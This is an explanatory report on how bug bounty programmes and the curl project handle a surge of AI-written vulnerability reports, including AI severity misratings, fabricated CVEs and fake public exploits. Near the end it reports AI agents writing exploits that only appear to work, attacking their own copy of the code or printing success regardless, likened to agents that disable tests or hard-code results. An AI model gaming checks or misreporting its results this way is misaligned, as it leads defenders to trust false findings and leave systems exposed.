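Apple already requires vulnerability reports to include a working exploit or a reliable demonstration, with numbered steps and an explanation of the security impact. In June 2026 it also limited how many reports each researcher can have open at once, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). Apple has not disclosed the limit. Researchers who reach it reportedly must wait 30 days before filing again, though they can request a higher limit for urgent findings. Apple can also suspend a researcher's open reports for 180 days after repeated unvalidated AI submissions, and expel researchers who receive more than two suspensions.

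A cap on reports per account gives researchers a reason to check their findings and send the best ones first, and it stops one automated system from filling the queue. But it restricts researchers who find many real vulnerabilities as much as those who submit careless reports. People may also get around the cap by opening several accounts.

In August 2026, *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, gave an example of the harm such a cap can do. Bynario, a seven-person start-up in Milan, said it had found more than 50 potential macOS flaws in three weeks with ChatGPT's help. One was in Screen Sharing, the feature for controlling a Mac remotely, and could let an attacker take over the machine. When Bynario tried to report it, Apple's system refused the report because Bynario had reached its limit.

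This much seems to be true, although the account of the refusal comes from Bynario. Ticong adds that Apple later contacted the researchers and investigated the flaw. The headline is less accurate, because the report never entered a queue where other people's junk reports could bury it. Bynario's own open reports had already reached Apple's cap, and the flood of junk contributed only by leading Apple to introduce that cap. The $200,000 is the upper end of an estimated black-market price, not a bounty that Apple offered. The attack also worked only if an old form of password login was switched on.

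Neither article gives the length of the delay. Apple's update notes for macOS 26.6 credit Bynario's founder and two other researchers with finding CVE-2026-43760. Ticong mentions this right after the Screen Sharing story but does not explicitly say that it is the same flaw. If it is, Apple had published a fix by 5 August, at most about nine weeks after introducing the cap. The case shows that a cap can block a valid and fairly serious report, but it does not show that users were exposed for long as a result.

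Apple could reduce this risk by looking at a researcher's history. GitHub uses track records to decide how much access a newcomer to its bug bounty program gets, so a new account starts with little. This puts capable first-time reporters at a disadvantage.

### Closing a programme

Google's March proof requirement did not solve its problem. In April it ended rewards and credit for code flaws in projects in its two lower tiers, and on 1 October it stopped accepting reports of code flaws in projects of any tier. Google explained that automated submissions had increased sharply and that the "vast majority" of them were "not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has not published how many submissions it received or what share were invalid, so outsiders can't tell how much the proof requirement helped before there were too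 many submissions for it to be enough.

The closure is narrower than some headlines suggested. Google still accepts reports about how its open-source software is built and distributed, such as exposed passwords that would let an attacker publish a false version. Reports submitted before October keep their place, and some flaws that affect Google Cloud can go to another programme. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) adds that Google plans to redesign the closed part and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, Google directs people to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays $100 to $15,000 for security improvements that have stayed in a project for a month.

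A freeze on reports immediately frees the people who were reviewing them, but it also turns away every real vulnerability that would have arrived that way. The finder may then give up, publish the flaw or sell it. Ellis accepts limits on intake as a way to gain time but calls them the wrong long-term answer, since a flaw remains dangerous even if nobody has time to read the report. He would rather teach researchers to check their findings, give them better tools and redesign triage. Microsoft can follow that advice more easily than a team of seven, some of whom have only a few hours a week.

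### Handling minor flaws in public

curl took a different course on 26 October 2026. Under *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity should report it as a public issue on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private on HackerOne. Researchers who are unsure can still use HackerOne, where the team will tell them how severe it considers the flaw. If the answer is low or medium, it closes and publishes the report and asks them to resubmit it on GitHub. Over the past few years, the team could quickly place more than 90 per cent of submissions below high.

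*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes what happens next. A maintainer gives any issue with a possible security angle the tag `vuln:ASSESS`, and anyone may comment. After the assessment, the team removes that tag and applies one of three others:

| Tag | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| `vuln:NONE` | No security risk, or too little to count | The team treats it as an ordinary bug |
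| `vuln:LOW` | Confirmed, low severity | Fix merged when ready, then a CVE and advisory |
| `vuln:MEDIUM` | Confirmed, medium severity | Fix merged when ready, then a CVE and advisory |

Anyone with a convincing argument can have an assessment reopened. The team also drafts advisories in public, but it sends the full CVE record to the central catalogue only when it releases the corrected version, which may be several weeks later.

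Stenberg expects this approach to spread the work on a report among more people, not to reduce it. He also hopes it will lead to better fixes. Whenever curl announced a batch of vulnerabilities, researchers with AI tools immediately searched the fixes for omissions and the nearby code for similar mistakes. With the work in public, they can do this before the release.

The drawback is that attackers can read the reports too. They previously had to work out which of curl's published fixes repaired a vulnerability, but now they can filter the issues by tag and may see a flaw before any fix exists. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws, but accepts it because the flaws are "not terrible".

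That defence depends on correct severity ratings. He thinks a researcher is unlikely to post a dangerous flaw publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. The remaining danger is a flaw whose importance neither the reporter nor the team recognises at first. If the report is already public, the team can raise the severity but can't make the report private again.

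The curl team discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but CVE rules allow a finder to appeal, and another organisation could then issue the entry. The team instead raised its threshold for treating a problem as a vulnerability. Many AI-found problems require a sequence of options that no real program is likely to use, and Stenberg wrote in November that curl now tags more of these `vuln:NONE`.

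Early results are mixed. None of the eight reports in the week to 21 November proved to be a vulnerability, and they were easy to turn into ordinary bugs because they were already in the right place. The public issues have also given newcomers something to work on. Of the fourteen people who had contributed at least ten changes to curl in 2026, five were new that year. Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's contributions, so some of the work has shifted to review. The policy had been in force for less than four weeks, and the number of reports had fallen anyway during that time.

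### Why curl and Google disagree

Three weeks after Google complained about invalid submissions, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports to curl had been "practically gone" since spring. Every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months still involved AI to some extent.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Stenberg was talking about reports of things that do not exist. Google's "not valid" probably covers much more. According to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026), Google's March complaint included invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, but also real coding errors that had little effect on security or were in code that never runs. In April, when Stenberg was praising the quality of curl's reports, about 85 per cent of them did not describe a vulnerability, so by that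 standard Google could fairly have called the vast majority of them invalid too.

The confirmation rate also depends on how serious a flaw must be to count as a vulnerability. Google's rules cover flaws "substantially affecting" the confidentiality or integrity of user data, while curl has issued CVEs for very minor problems. Because curl is now raising its threshold, its confirmation rate will fall even if the reports stay the same. At April's rate, about one in four weeks with eight reports would have no confirmed vulnerability, so the week without one in November is not evidence of this on its own.

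Definitions don't show whether Google still receives many invented reports. Its October statement gives no breakdown, and its description of hallucinated findings dates from March, when the reports sent to curl began to improve. Google may have seen a similar improvement since then and still found most submissions worthless.

Paying for reports probably attracts some bad ones, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a flood of them. Payment could explain a real difference between curl and Google, since curl had stopped paying and Google had not. But Microsoft also pays, and the share of its reports with nothing to fix fell to 24 per cent. At Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member described a 600 per cent rise in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty. Stenberg had noticed in 2025 that many senders apparently believe they are helping.

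The choice of target may matter more. An AI agent can download, build and run curl, a single mature program, so checking a suspected crash is relatively easy. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they saw the same trend towards more and better reports. He called the poll unscientific, and those who answered mostly maintain well-known software. Google's programme covers flagship products, low-priority projects and insecure code examples in documentation, where a report can't be checked by reproducing a crash. However, Google's March rule applied to memory corruption in its most important projects, so bad reports were evidently reaching those too.

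Senders also differ in how much they check. Ross McKerchar, security chief at the company Sophos, told the *Financial Times* that some AI developers had built systems that scan software and submit reports fully automatically, which were "creating absolute carnage". Google complained specifically about automated submissions. One possibility is that these systems overwhelm programmes covering many projects with thousands of unchecked findings, while curl's reports come mainly from people who chose curl and tested their findings. Google's own AI agents find large numbers of real flaws in its software, so the use of AI can't be the whole problem. But testing this explanation would require results by type of sender, which no programme has published.

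Google could resolve most of the uncertainty by stating how many of its invalid reports were fabricated and how many described real bugs with no security importance. That breakdown should also guide its redesign, because requiring stricter proof would keep out fabricated reports but not necessarily reports of harmless bugs, which can include a working reproducer.

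## Deciding whether a real bug is a vulnerability

By mid-2026, AI-written vulnerability reports usually described a real bug, but the model often misjudged whether an attacker could use it or how much harm it could do. Aas (2026), a co-founder of the certificate provider Let's Encrypt, wrote in July that models still commonly got severity or exploitability wrong. Stenberg agrees, but notes in *ignore the slop* that human reporters are also bad at judging them.

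### What an assessor needs to know

To decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, an assessor asks who controls the input that triggers it, what the developers promise in the documentation, what access an attacker needs and what the attacker gains. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* answers these questions for many common cases, with reasons.

curl has to cope with hostile servers, but it trusts the person who types the command. *not a security issue*, a May 2026 article about AI scanners, has an example. One scanner in that article found that curl works through the parts of a web form with no limit on depth, and crashed it with a 150,000-line configuration file. The bug is real. But an attacker who can choose someone's curl commands could make that person run something much worse, so curl does not count it as a vulnerability.

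Documentation matters because the curl project guarantees secure behaviour only when programs use its functions as described. If the code contradicts the documentation, the assessor has to ask whether anyone relied on the documented behaviour for protection. For example, a function that raises an error when it should return nothing has an ordinary bug, but one that fails to make text safe to show on a web page when it should has a vulnerability.

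curl also sets a higher bar for attacks that require a presence on the victim's machine or local network, since such an attacker can probably do worse already. And it rarely counts a crash caused by a malicious server, which could disrupt the transfer anyway by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data.

A dispute over one bug shows how these answers combine. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a certificate for `*.example.com` covers names such as `www.example.com`. curl also wrongly accepted it for `.example.com`, with nothing before the dot, which in principle could let an attacker impersonate a site. But the internet's naming system does not allow such a name, so the victim's computer would need its own entry for it. In most cases, an attacker would need privileges on that computer to add one. The attacker would also need to run a server with a matching certificate,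 and curl would have to be using certain encryption libraries.

The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE. The finder appealed to MITRE, which has the final say in such disputes. *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that MITRE asked the team for its reasons three times before agreeing with it in June. Stenberg defends the refusal on the grounds that each CVE creates work for security teams around the world, none of which falls on curl.

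The same questions led to the opposite conclusion in September, when Luna Tong at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a flaw found with its OSS Scanner. The flaw was a *use-after-free*, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. When an application uploads data to a malicious server, the server can pause the upload, send part of a response and break off the transfer. Then curl releases the memory for that transfer but keeps a pointer to it. While cleaning up, curl can write data from the server into the same memory and treat part of that data as the address of code to run.

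Here a remote server controls the input, the application has used curl normally, and the attacker may be able to run code on the victim's machine without prior access to it. The team rated the flaw high, which Stenberg noted was only the third such rating since 2021. In *A UAF turned RCE*, he explains why it was not critical. The upload has to be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has only about 23 bytes for the payload, the memory has to be laid out in a pattern that differs between systems, and most attempts would just crash curl.

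### Mythos on curl

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Someone with access ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the project the results on 6 May. The scan listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl security team spent some hours reviewing them and accepted one as a vulnerability. It judged another an ordinary bug and the other three false positives, because those three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

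"Confirmed" meant that the model had rechecked each finding against the source code. Rechecking can catch an invented function or a misread line, but it can't establish that the behaviour violates a guarantee made to users.

The one vulnerability had low severity. It is probably the one described in a curl advisory from 24 June, which credits a 6 May report "powered by Mythos". The advisory recommends that anyone who cannot update avoid unencrypted mail, FTP and LDAP transfers.

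Mythos did better on findings it did not call vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty well-explained bugs in the whole report and "barely any false positives". The scan probably missed many vulnerabilities, though. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 during 2026, so Mythos overlooked many unless most were already known or entered the code after May.

### OSS Scanner on curl

Through its OSS Scanner service, Anthropic scans important open-source projects on its own machines. After the September find, Stenberg thought it could be useful for curl to join. On 5 November the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the scanner rated one medium and 44 low. It listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs. The team had not yet analysed those 23 when *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) published the results for the 45.

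| The curl team's verdict | Mythos, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 45 |

The fix proposed in the completely wrong finding would have replaced correct code in curl with a version that introduced the vulnerability the fix was meant to prevent.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91 per cent) described real defects, but only five (11 per cent) were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. About 43 per cent of the other vulnerability reports curl had received in 2026 were ordinary bugs, compared with 80 per cent of the scanner's findings. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities.

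Stenberg's main reason for the downgrades is that AI tools find problems no user has ever run into. Some appear only with an unlikely combination of options. In others, he wrote in October, the unexpected behaviour happens every time, so any programmer whose application triggered it would notice at once.

Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities earlier in the year, since curl had raised its threshold by then. Stenberg does not say how many, so the scanner's 11 per cent isn't fully comparable with older rates. The scanner also labelled these findings only as low-severity vulnerabilities, when they were ordinary bugs. The distinction matters to curl because every vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE.

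The team still had to read 45 overlong reports within days, and on 18 November eleven of the bugs remained unfixed. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. But two months earlier, the same tool had found one of the worst curl flaws in years, and finding one flaw like that may justify reading many trivial reports.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's published rates look far better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found 1,587 (90.6 per cent) valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as high or critical; the other 493 valid findings were less serious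 than Mythos had estimated. Anthropic (2026) reported that reviewers had assessed 6,376 findings of all severities by 2 November and found 94.2 per cent of them valid.

Most of the difference from curl's 11 per cent comes from how Anthropic defines "valid". Its figure includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model (its written or unwritten assumptions about what attackers can do). By that standard, most of the 36 ordinary bugs in curl would probably have counted as valid, and OSS Scanner would have scored about 91 per cent on curl, almost the same as Anthropic's 90.6. The two figures are compatible because 91 per cent is the share of reports that describe something real, while 11 per cent is the share that need a CVE.

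The judges differ too. The firms Anthropic engaged reproduce and rate a bug before the maintainers have seen it. Anthropic acknowledges that a firm can be wrong and that only the maintainers' response shows whether they accept the finding. It considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings by November, but many of the rest were unpatched only because no one had had time to work on them.

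*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings in Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Among findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. The real gap may be wider. Maintainers' ratings typically come from published advisories, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), and a maintainer who decides that a bug is not a vulnerability has no reason to publish one.

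Garrity also doubts the share of valid findings, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This evidence is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and files a new one, which often has no bearing on whether the bug was real. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data for prioritising vulnerabilities.

curl is also an unusually hard target. Before Mythos, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in less than a year, on top of years of automated testing and paid audits. That left fewer real vulnerabilities to find, and the lower base rate reduces any tool's precision. In addition, Anthropic's 1,752 findings all had high or critical ratings from Mythos, whereas OSS Scanner rated nearly all of its curl findings low. A small disagreement about a low-rated flaw is enough to turn it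 into an ordinary bug.

Anthropic applied the 62.4 per cent confirmation rate among reviewed findings to all 6,202 findings rated high or critical, and predicted that nearly 3,900 would be confirmed. That prediction holds only if the unreviewed findings would be confirmed at the same rate. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that the software security company Echo doubts the reviewed findings were selected at random.

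### Giving the model the project's rules

Curl's policy covers much of what the models got wrong about the project, so one remedy is to have them read it. The scanners in *not a security issue* found the policy in the code repository and applied it without a person's help. They classified the crash from the 150,000-line configuration file and a small memory leak as ordinary bugs. The article reports less noise than in similar scans of projects without a written policy, but gives no counts.

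The Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, tried this on a larger scale in August 2026. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans of 230 repositories with the newer Claude Mythos 5. Before the scans, 75 project committees worked out threat models stating what each project trusts and what it leaves to its users. Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one, because the model did less work rediscovering known design decisions. The foundation reports few false positives but gives no rate. Anthropic donated the computing capacity.

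A scanner can also apply such rules too readily. curl's policy excludes most crashes, and an attack through September's use-after-free would most likely have caused a crash. A tool that considered only that outcome and cited the policy would have dismissed the most serious curl flaw of the year before anyone read the finding.

### How well models score severity

Many organisations rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attack works over a network and whether it needs special privileges, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Each row of the table applies version 3.1 to the same code, the image library with the overflow from the first section.

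| What the assessor believes | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can send an image to a web service and take it over | 9.8 | Critical |
| Only an administrator of the service can send the image | 7.2 | High |
| A person has to open the image on their computer, and the attacker can then run code there | 7.8 | High |
| A person has to open the image, and the program merely crashes | 5.5 | Medium |

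A model cannot determine which row applies from the library's code alone. The curl project does not use CVSS, because its team thinks CVSS often produces unsuitable ratings.

*Narratives Mislead* (2026) tests models on bug bounty reports and compares their CVSS scores with those agreed during triage. It treats an error of two or more severity levels, such as critical instead of medium, as high-risk. In one case, reading a single question differently changed the score by up to 1.4 points. The report did not state who calls the vulnerable function, so the people who triaged it and some of the models reached opposite conclusions about where an attack could come from. A better model would not have helped without that information.

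The same problem may explain a result in a much larger study. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had ChatGPT, Llama, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini models score more than 31,000 recent CVEs. The models clearly beat a simple baseline at judging whether an attack would make a system unavailable, but only modestly at judging how complex the attack is. ChatGPT-5 was the most precise. The models got many of the same CVEs wrong, so combining their answers improved the results only marginally. A team that checks one model's score against another's should therefore not treat agreement as independent confirmation.

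Some companies do not want to send details of unpublished flaws to an outside provider, so *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) compared cloud models with models that run on a company's own computers. It found that one of the latter, the small CodeLlama2-7B, performed nearly as well as the cloud models. This does not establish that CodeLlama2-7B is accurate enough to set priorities.

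Studies based on published CVEs also leave out the decision about whether a bug is a vulnerability, which caused most of the trouble at curl. Someone has already decided that each entry is a vulnerability, so the models never score an ordinary bug.

### What a wrong rating does to the order of patching

Echo compared Mythos's severity ratings for 27 findings that had received CVEs with later ratings from independent scorers and the maintainers. Mythos had rated eight findings critical, 15 high and four medium. The later ratings were one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. The ratings differed for 14 findings, and Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 of them.

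One of the overstated flaws was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running tasks for other programs. Mythos rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. A team that worked through the 27 flaws in order of Mythos's severity ratings would have fixed this one before any of the 15 rated high.

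The delay adds up in a long queue. Suppose a tool rates 100 findings high or critical, with the same accuracy as Mythos in Anthropic's May figures, and a team can deal with ten a week. About 62 of the ratings would be correct. If the team works in no particular order and each finding takes the same effort, after five weeks it will have fixed about 31 serious flaws, with 31 left. With correct ratings, it would have fixed 50, leaving 12. In practice the difference would be somewhat smaller, because rejecting an invalid finding usually takes less time than fixing a real one.

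An understated rating can leave a serious flaw open, because the team may never get to the findings rated low. Only one of Echo's 27 findings was understated, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq. But that doesn't show that understatement is rare, because Anthropic prioritizes high and critical findings when it sends them for review. Any understated flaws would most likely be among the 16,817 candidates that Mythos had rated below high by May, and few people had looked at those.

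Even a correct severity score is an incomplete guide to what to patch first. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which analysts also assess whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much harm it would do to the organisation's mission or to people. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues) tested how three small, older models (ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5) made these assessments for 384 vulnerabilities. Each model was tested with 12 prompt styles and three invented organisations, and each combination was run three times, for a total of 124,416 queries.

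The models tended to do better on vulnerabilities published after their training data ended. The researchers suggest that the training data contained outdated assessments of the older vulnerabilities. If so, that would be a reason to give a model the current record instead of relying on what it learned in training. They did not test this explanation directly, and the newer vulnerabilities may simply have been easier. The question about harm to the organisation was artificial, because the prompt described the organisation's risk profile, which was also the answer key. A real team would have to supply this information itself.

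Apache orders its reports by how people actually deploy the software, and tells volunteers when a high-severity finding is in code that nobody reaches so that they can leave it for later. A project can do this only for typical users, and Stenberg points out that curl's ratings cannot reflect how any particular user runs it. September's use-after-free gave a hospital that uploads files to servers outside its control good reason to update the same day, but a hospital that uses curl only to download from its own servers could have waited for the next maintenance window.

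## Fabricated CVEs and exploits that do not work

The hospital deciding when to update curl could at least trust the CVE entry, because curl's own team had confirmed the flaw. Some other entries present a harmless bug as a vulnerability or describe a flaw that an AI model made up. Public exploits, the programs people share to demonstrate an attack, can be just as unreliable. A defender who tests a vulnerable server with a broken exploit may conclude that the server is safe.

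### How a CVE entry comes about

The CVE Program authorises software makers, researchers, vulnerability databases, national response teams and bug bounty companies to issue CVEs, each within an approved scope. An issuer considering a flaw in someone else's product should try to notify the supplier. But issuers of last resort, which have the broadest scopes, may skip this step if the supplier isn't an issuer itself, so a small open-source project can learn about a CVE in its own software from outsiders.

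The "reasonable evidence" an issuer needs does not have to include a reproducer. The entry must name a product that is or may be affected and give the type or cause of the flaw, but nobody has to run the software. If a supplier says that a vulnerability exists, other issuers should agree, but the rules contain no matching instruction for when a supplier says that it doesn't exist.

Issuers can add a severity score, and anyone can email NIST to ask for a separate one. Curl does not use CVSS, so other organisations score its flaws, and the project warns users to judge for themselves whether those organisations know enough to do so.

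Anyone may dispute a CVE entry, first with the issuer and then with the bodies above it. The issuer can reject the entry, with an explanation, or leave it in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag. VulDB, a vulnerability database that issues CVEs, revokes only entries that are entirely wrong, and tags others as disputed if the objection is reasonable. Disputes can take months. Stenberg records that the one over curl's wildcard certificates lasted from 10 February to 24 June 2026. No entry existed during that dispute, but a false entry would normally stay in circulation while it was being disputed.

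### CVE-2020-19909

CVE-2020-19909 predates the wave of AI reports but shows how this goes wrong. curl's `--retry-delay` option sets how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. curl multiplied that number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a very large number caused an overflow. *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (Stenberg, 2023) gives an example in which a requested wait of about 585 million years became 384 milliseconds (the post says seconds, which a reader corrected).

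In July 2019, someone reported a bug to the curl project as a security problem. The curl team decided it was an ordinary bug, fixed it within two days and released the fix that September. On 22 August 2023, an anonymous person had it published as a CVE. The team found out three days later from a message on its mailing list. By then the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had rated its severity 9.8 out of 10.

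Stenberg could not easily see which organisation had issued the entry. He asked MITRE to reject it, and MITRE refused. According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), MITRE argued that the overflow could make curl retry far more often than requested, which might overload a server. MITRE added the "disputed" tag instead. NVD does not remove entries that MITRE keeps, but it was willing to reconsider the score. Stenberg complains in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that NVD supported its proposed changes with links to Reddit discussions in which, as far as he knew, no curl developer had taken part. The score eventually fell to 3.3.

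MITRE's argument has some basis, since the overflow was real and could cause extra traffic. But the bug falls under curl's rule of trusting whoever types the command. People had told Stenberg that the only effective defence was to become a CVE issuer, and curl later did. Becoming an issuer gives a project the first say over its own CVEs, but only if it has time to join and run the process.

### What happens downstream

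Many vulnerability scanners compare the versions of installed software with the product data in CVE entries, without testing whether the flaw is there. Suppose the hospital's scanner had found curl 7.65.2 on a server in August 2023, and the hospital's rules gave engineers 14 days to fix critical flaws but set no deadline for low-severity ones. The score of 9.8 would have started a 14-day deadline, and the later score of 3.3 would have removed it, although nothing about the server had changed. While the deadline applied, an engineer would have had to install an update or write an exception for the compliance report. If the server came from an outside supplier, the hospital would probably have asked the supplier for a fix too.

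The real entry spread this way. Ubuntu marked its version of curl as not affected. A reader of Stenberg's post found that Amazon Linux had rated the bug 4.0, with fixes pending for two older releases. Another reader had worked on an open-source project whose users scanned it with corporate tools. Over four years, those users opened roughly 50 issues about CVEs in the project's libraries, none of which was exploitable in the project. Most of those CVEs were presumably genuine, but a false one would lead to the same enquiries.

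These are anecdotes, and none of the readers reports the hours or money lost. The total could be large even if each organisation loses little. Ten minutes at each of 10,000 organisations would be almost 1,700 hours, though nobody has counted how many organisations acted on this entry.

NIST's decision to score fewer CVEs itself may sometimes help, since the inflated score in this case came from NVD.

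### What AI models get wrong

A model can cite a CVE number that nobody has issued. Searching the public catalogue usually exposes this, but a missing record is not proof, because issuers reserve numbers in advance and have up to 72 hours to publish the record after making a number public. The wrong citations that Hu and colleagues found in Sonnet 5's answers covered several kinds of outside knowledge, so they can't be used to calculate how often the model invents CVE numbers.

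An invented flaw is harder to spot when it has a genuine CVE number, because a search for the number finds a normal-looking record. Somebody has to compare the description with the product's code to expose it. The 54 AI-invented CVEs that Constantin described were of this kind. Fifty-four is tiny compared with the nearly 42,000 CVEs that NIST analysed in 2025, but the count covers only one repository, so it is weak evidence of how many others exist.

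In other cases the CVE number and the flaw are both real but do not match. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, examined 102 test cases from *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025), which used language models to reproduce known vulnerabilities. In 58 of them, the CVE number inside the script differed from the one on its folder. Some of these scripts tested a different flaw from the one named on the folder. A team relying on the folder for CVE-2023-25668, for example, would have run a test for CVE-2023-25676.

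Mistakes like this can also lead to faulty attack detection. In July 2025, two researchers at the security company GreyNoise described exploits for Cisco products that they judged to be AI-generated (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025, *The PoC Pollution Problem*). One used a real CVE number but targeted a different web address from the one in the original research. Another appeared in captured internet traffic, so somebody had tried it. The security firm Horizon3, which had published a working exploit for the same flaw, confirmed that this exploit could not work. A detection rule based on its web address would have raised alerts about harmless attempts and missed real attacks. The GreyNoise researchers had experts to ask about the first exploit, and one of them estimated that it could otherwise have wasted a full day.

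### The React2Shell exploits

On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, released a fix for CVE-2025-55182, known as React2Shell. The flaw let strangers run code on servers that used React Server Components, and its severity score was 10.0 out of 10. Supposed exploits appeared within hours. Lachlan Davidson, who discovered the flaw, warned early the next day that many were not genuine (Davidson, 2025, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*). These worked only if a developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, which would be unsafe on any server. Publications and vulnerability databases had already cited some of them.

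*Red herrings and AI slop debunking React2Shell misinformation*, by the security company Miggo, explains why these exploits seemed to work. They came with their own demonstration server, which let visitors call a function that runs arbitrary code. Developers have no reason to expose that function in a real application. When Miggo tried the exploit on ordinary applications, it failed. The company found about a dozen copies of the same trick.

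Miggo called the fake exploits "AI slop" because they reminded it of coding agents that switch off tests or hard-code the expected result. That is plausible, but Miggo offers no direct evidence of who or what wrote them. Its own researchers and others at Datadog had followed a similar false lead in the code, so people could have made the mistake without AI. Davidson does not mention AI. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counts about 145 public exploits and finds that most do not trigger the flaw, but it does not attribute the fakes to AI either.

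AI-written exploits can also work. Darktrace's *AI LLM generated malware used to exploit React2Shell* describes an attack on one of the company's honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers) with malware that the company judged to be entirely AI-generated. So even if defenders could prove that AI wrote an exploit, they would still not know whether it works.

### How often AI-written exploits only appear to work

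*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write exploits for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit ran without errors and reported success. The researchers then traced the code each of these exploits had executed and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable part of the program. The other 51 (44 per cent) were false successes.

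Some exploits contained their own copy of the vulnerable code and attacked that instead of the real program. Others printed a success message regardless of the result. When the agents had only a description of the flaw and the source code, 58 per cent of apparent successes were false. The share fell to 33 per cent when the agents also received a likely path through the code to the flaw and their exploits had to reach the end of that path. The true share of false successes may be higher, since an exploit can reach the vulnerable code without exploiting the flaw.

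Chen used a different check, running the exploits on software that already had the fix. Of the 30 exploits for which this gave a result, 20 still reported success and so failed the check. One was meant to exploit a flaw in how OpenSSL, an encryption library, handles a malformed message. Instead, it called an OpenSSL function with an empty value, which crashes fixed versions too. Some of the 20 probably failed unfairly, because a few of the supposedly fixed systems came from outdated package sources that did not contain the fix.

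Researchers have reported much better results with other systems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, reproduced 82.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities in one collection and 54.3 per cent in another. Such rates depend on how strict the check for success is. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a checker and found that it accepted nearly every exploit. Most of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably write better exploits.

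### How a failed exploit misleads a defender

Suppose the hospital runs a website with the React2Shell flaw. On 4 December an engineer downloads a public exploit, runs it against the site and sees no effect, so the engineer marks the site as not vulnerable and schedules the update for January. The exploit works only on its own demonstration server and would have failed on any real site, even a vulnerable one. According to Davidson, a genuine exploit began circulating only about 30 hours after the announcement, so before then a failed test with a public exploit did not show that a site was safe. Trend Micro saw attacks surge between 5 and 8 December, when the hospital's site would still have been waiting for its update.

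A failed attack should reassure the engineer more if the exploit was likely to work on a vulnerable site. Suppose the engineer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the site is vulnerable. If the engineer tries an exploit that works on 95 per cent of vulnerable sites and it fails, that chance drops to 17 per cent. If only a quarter of the public exploits are genuine and the engineer picked one at random, it drops only to 75 per cent. Trying several exploits helps little if they are copies of each other.

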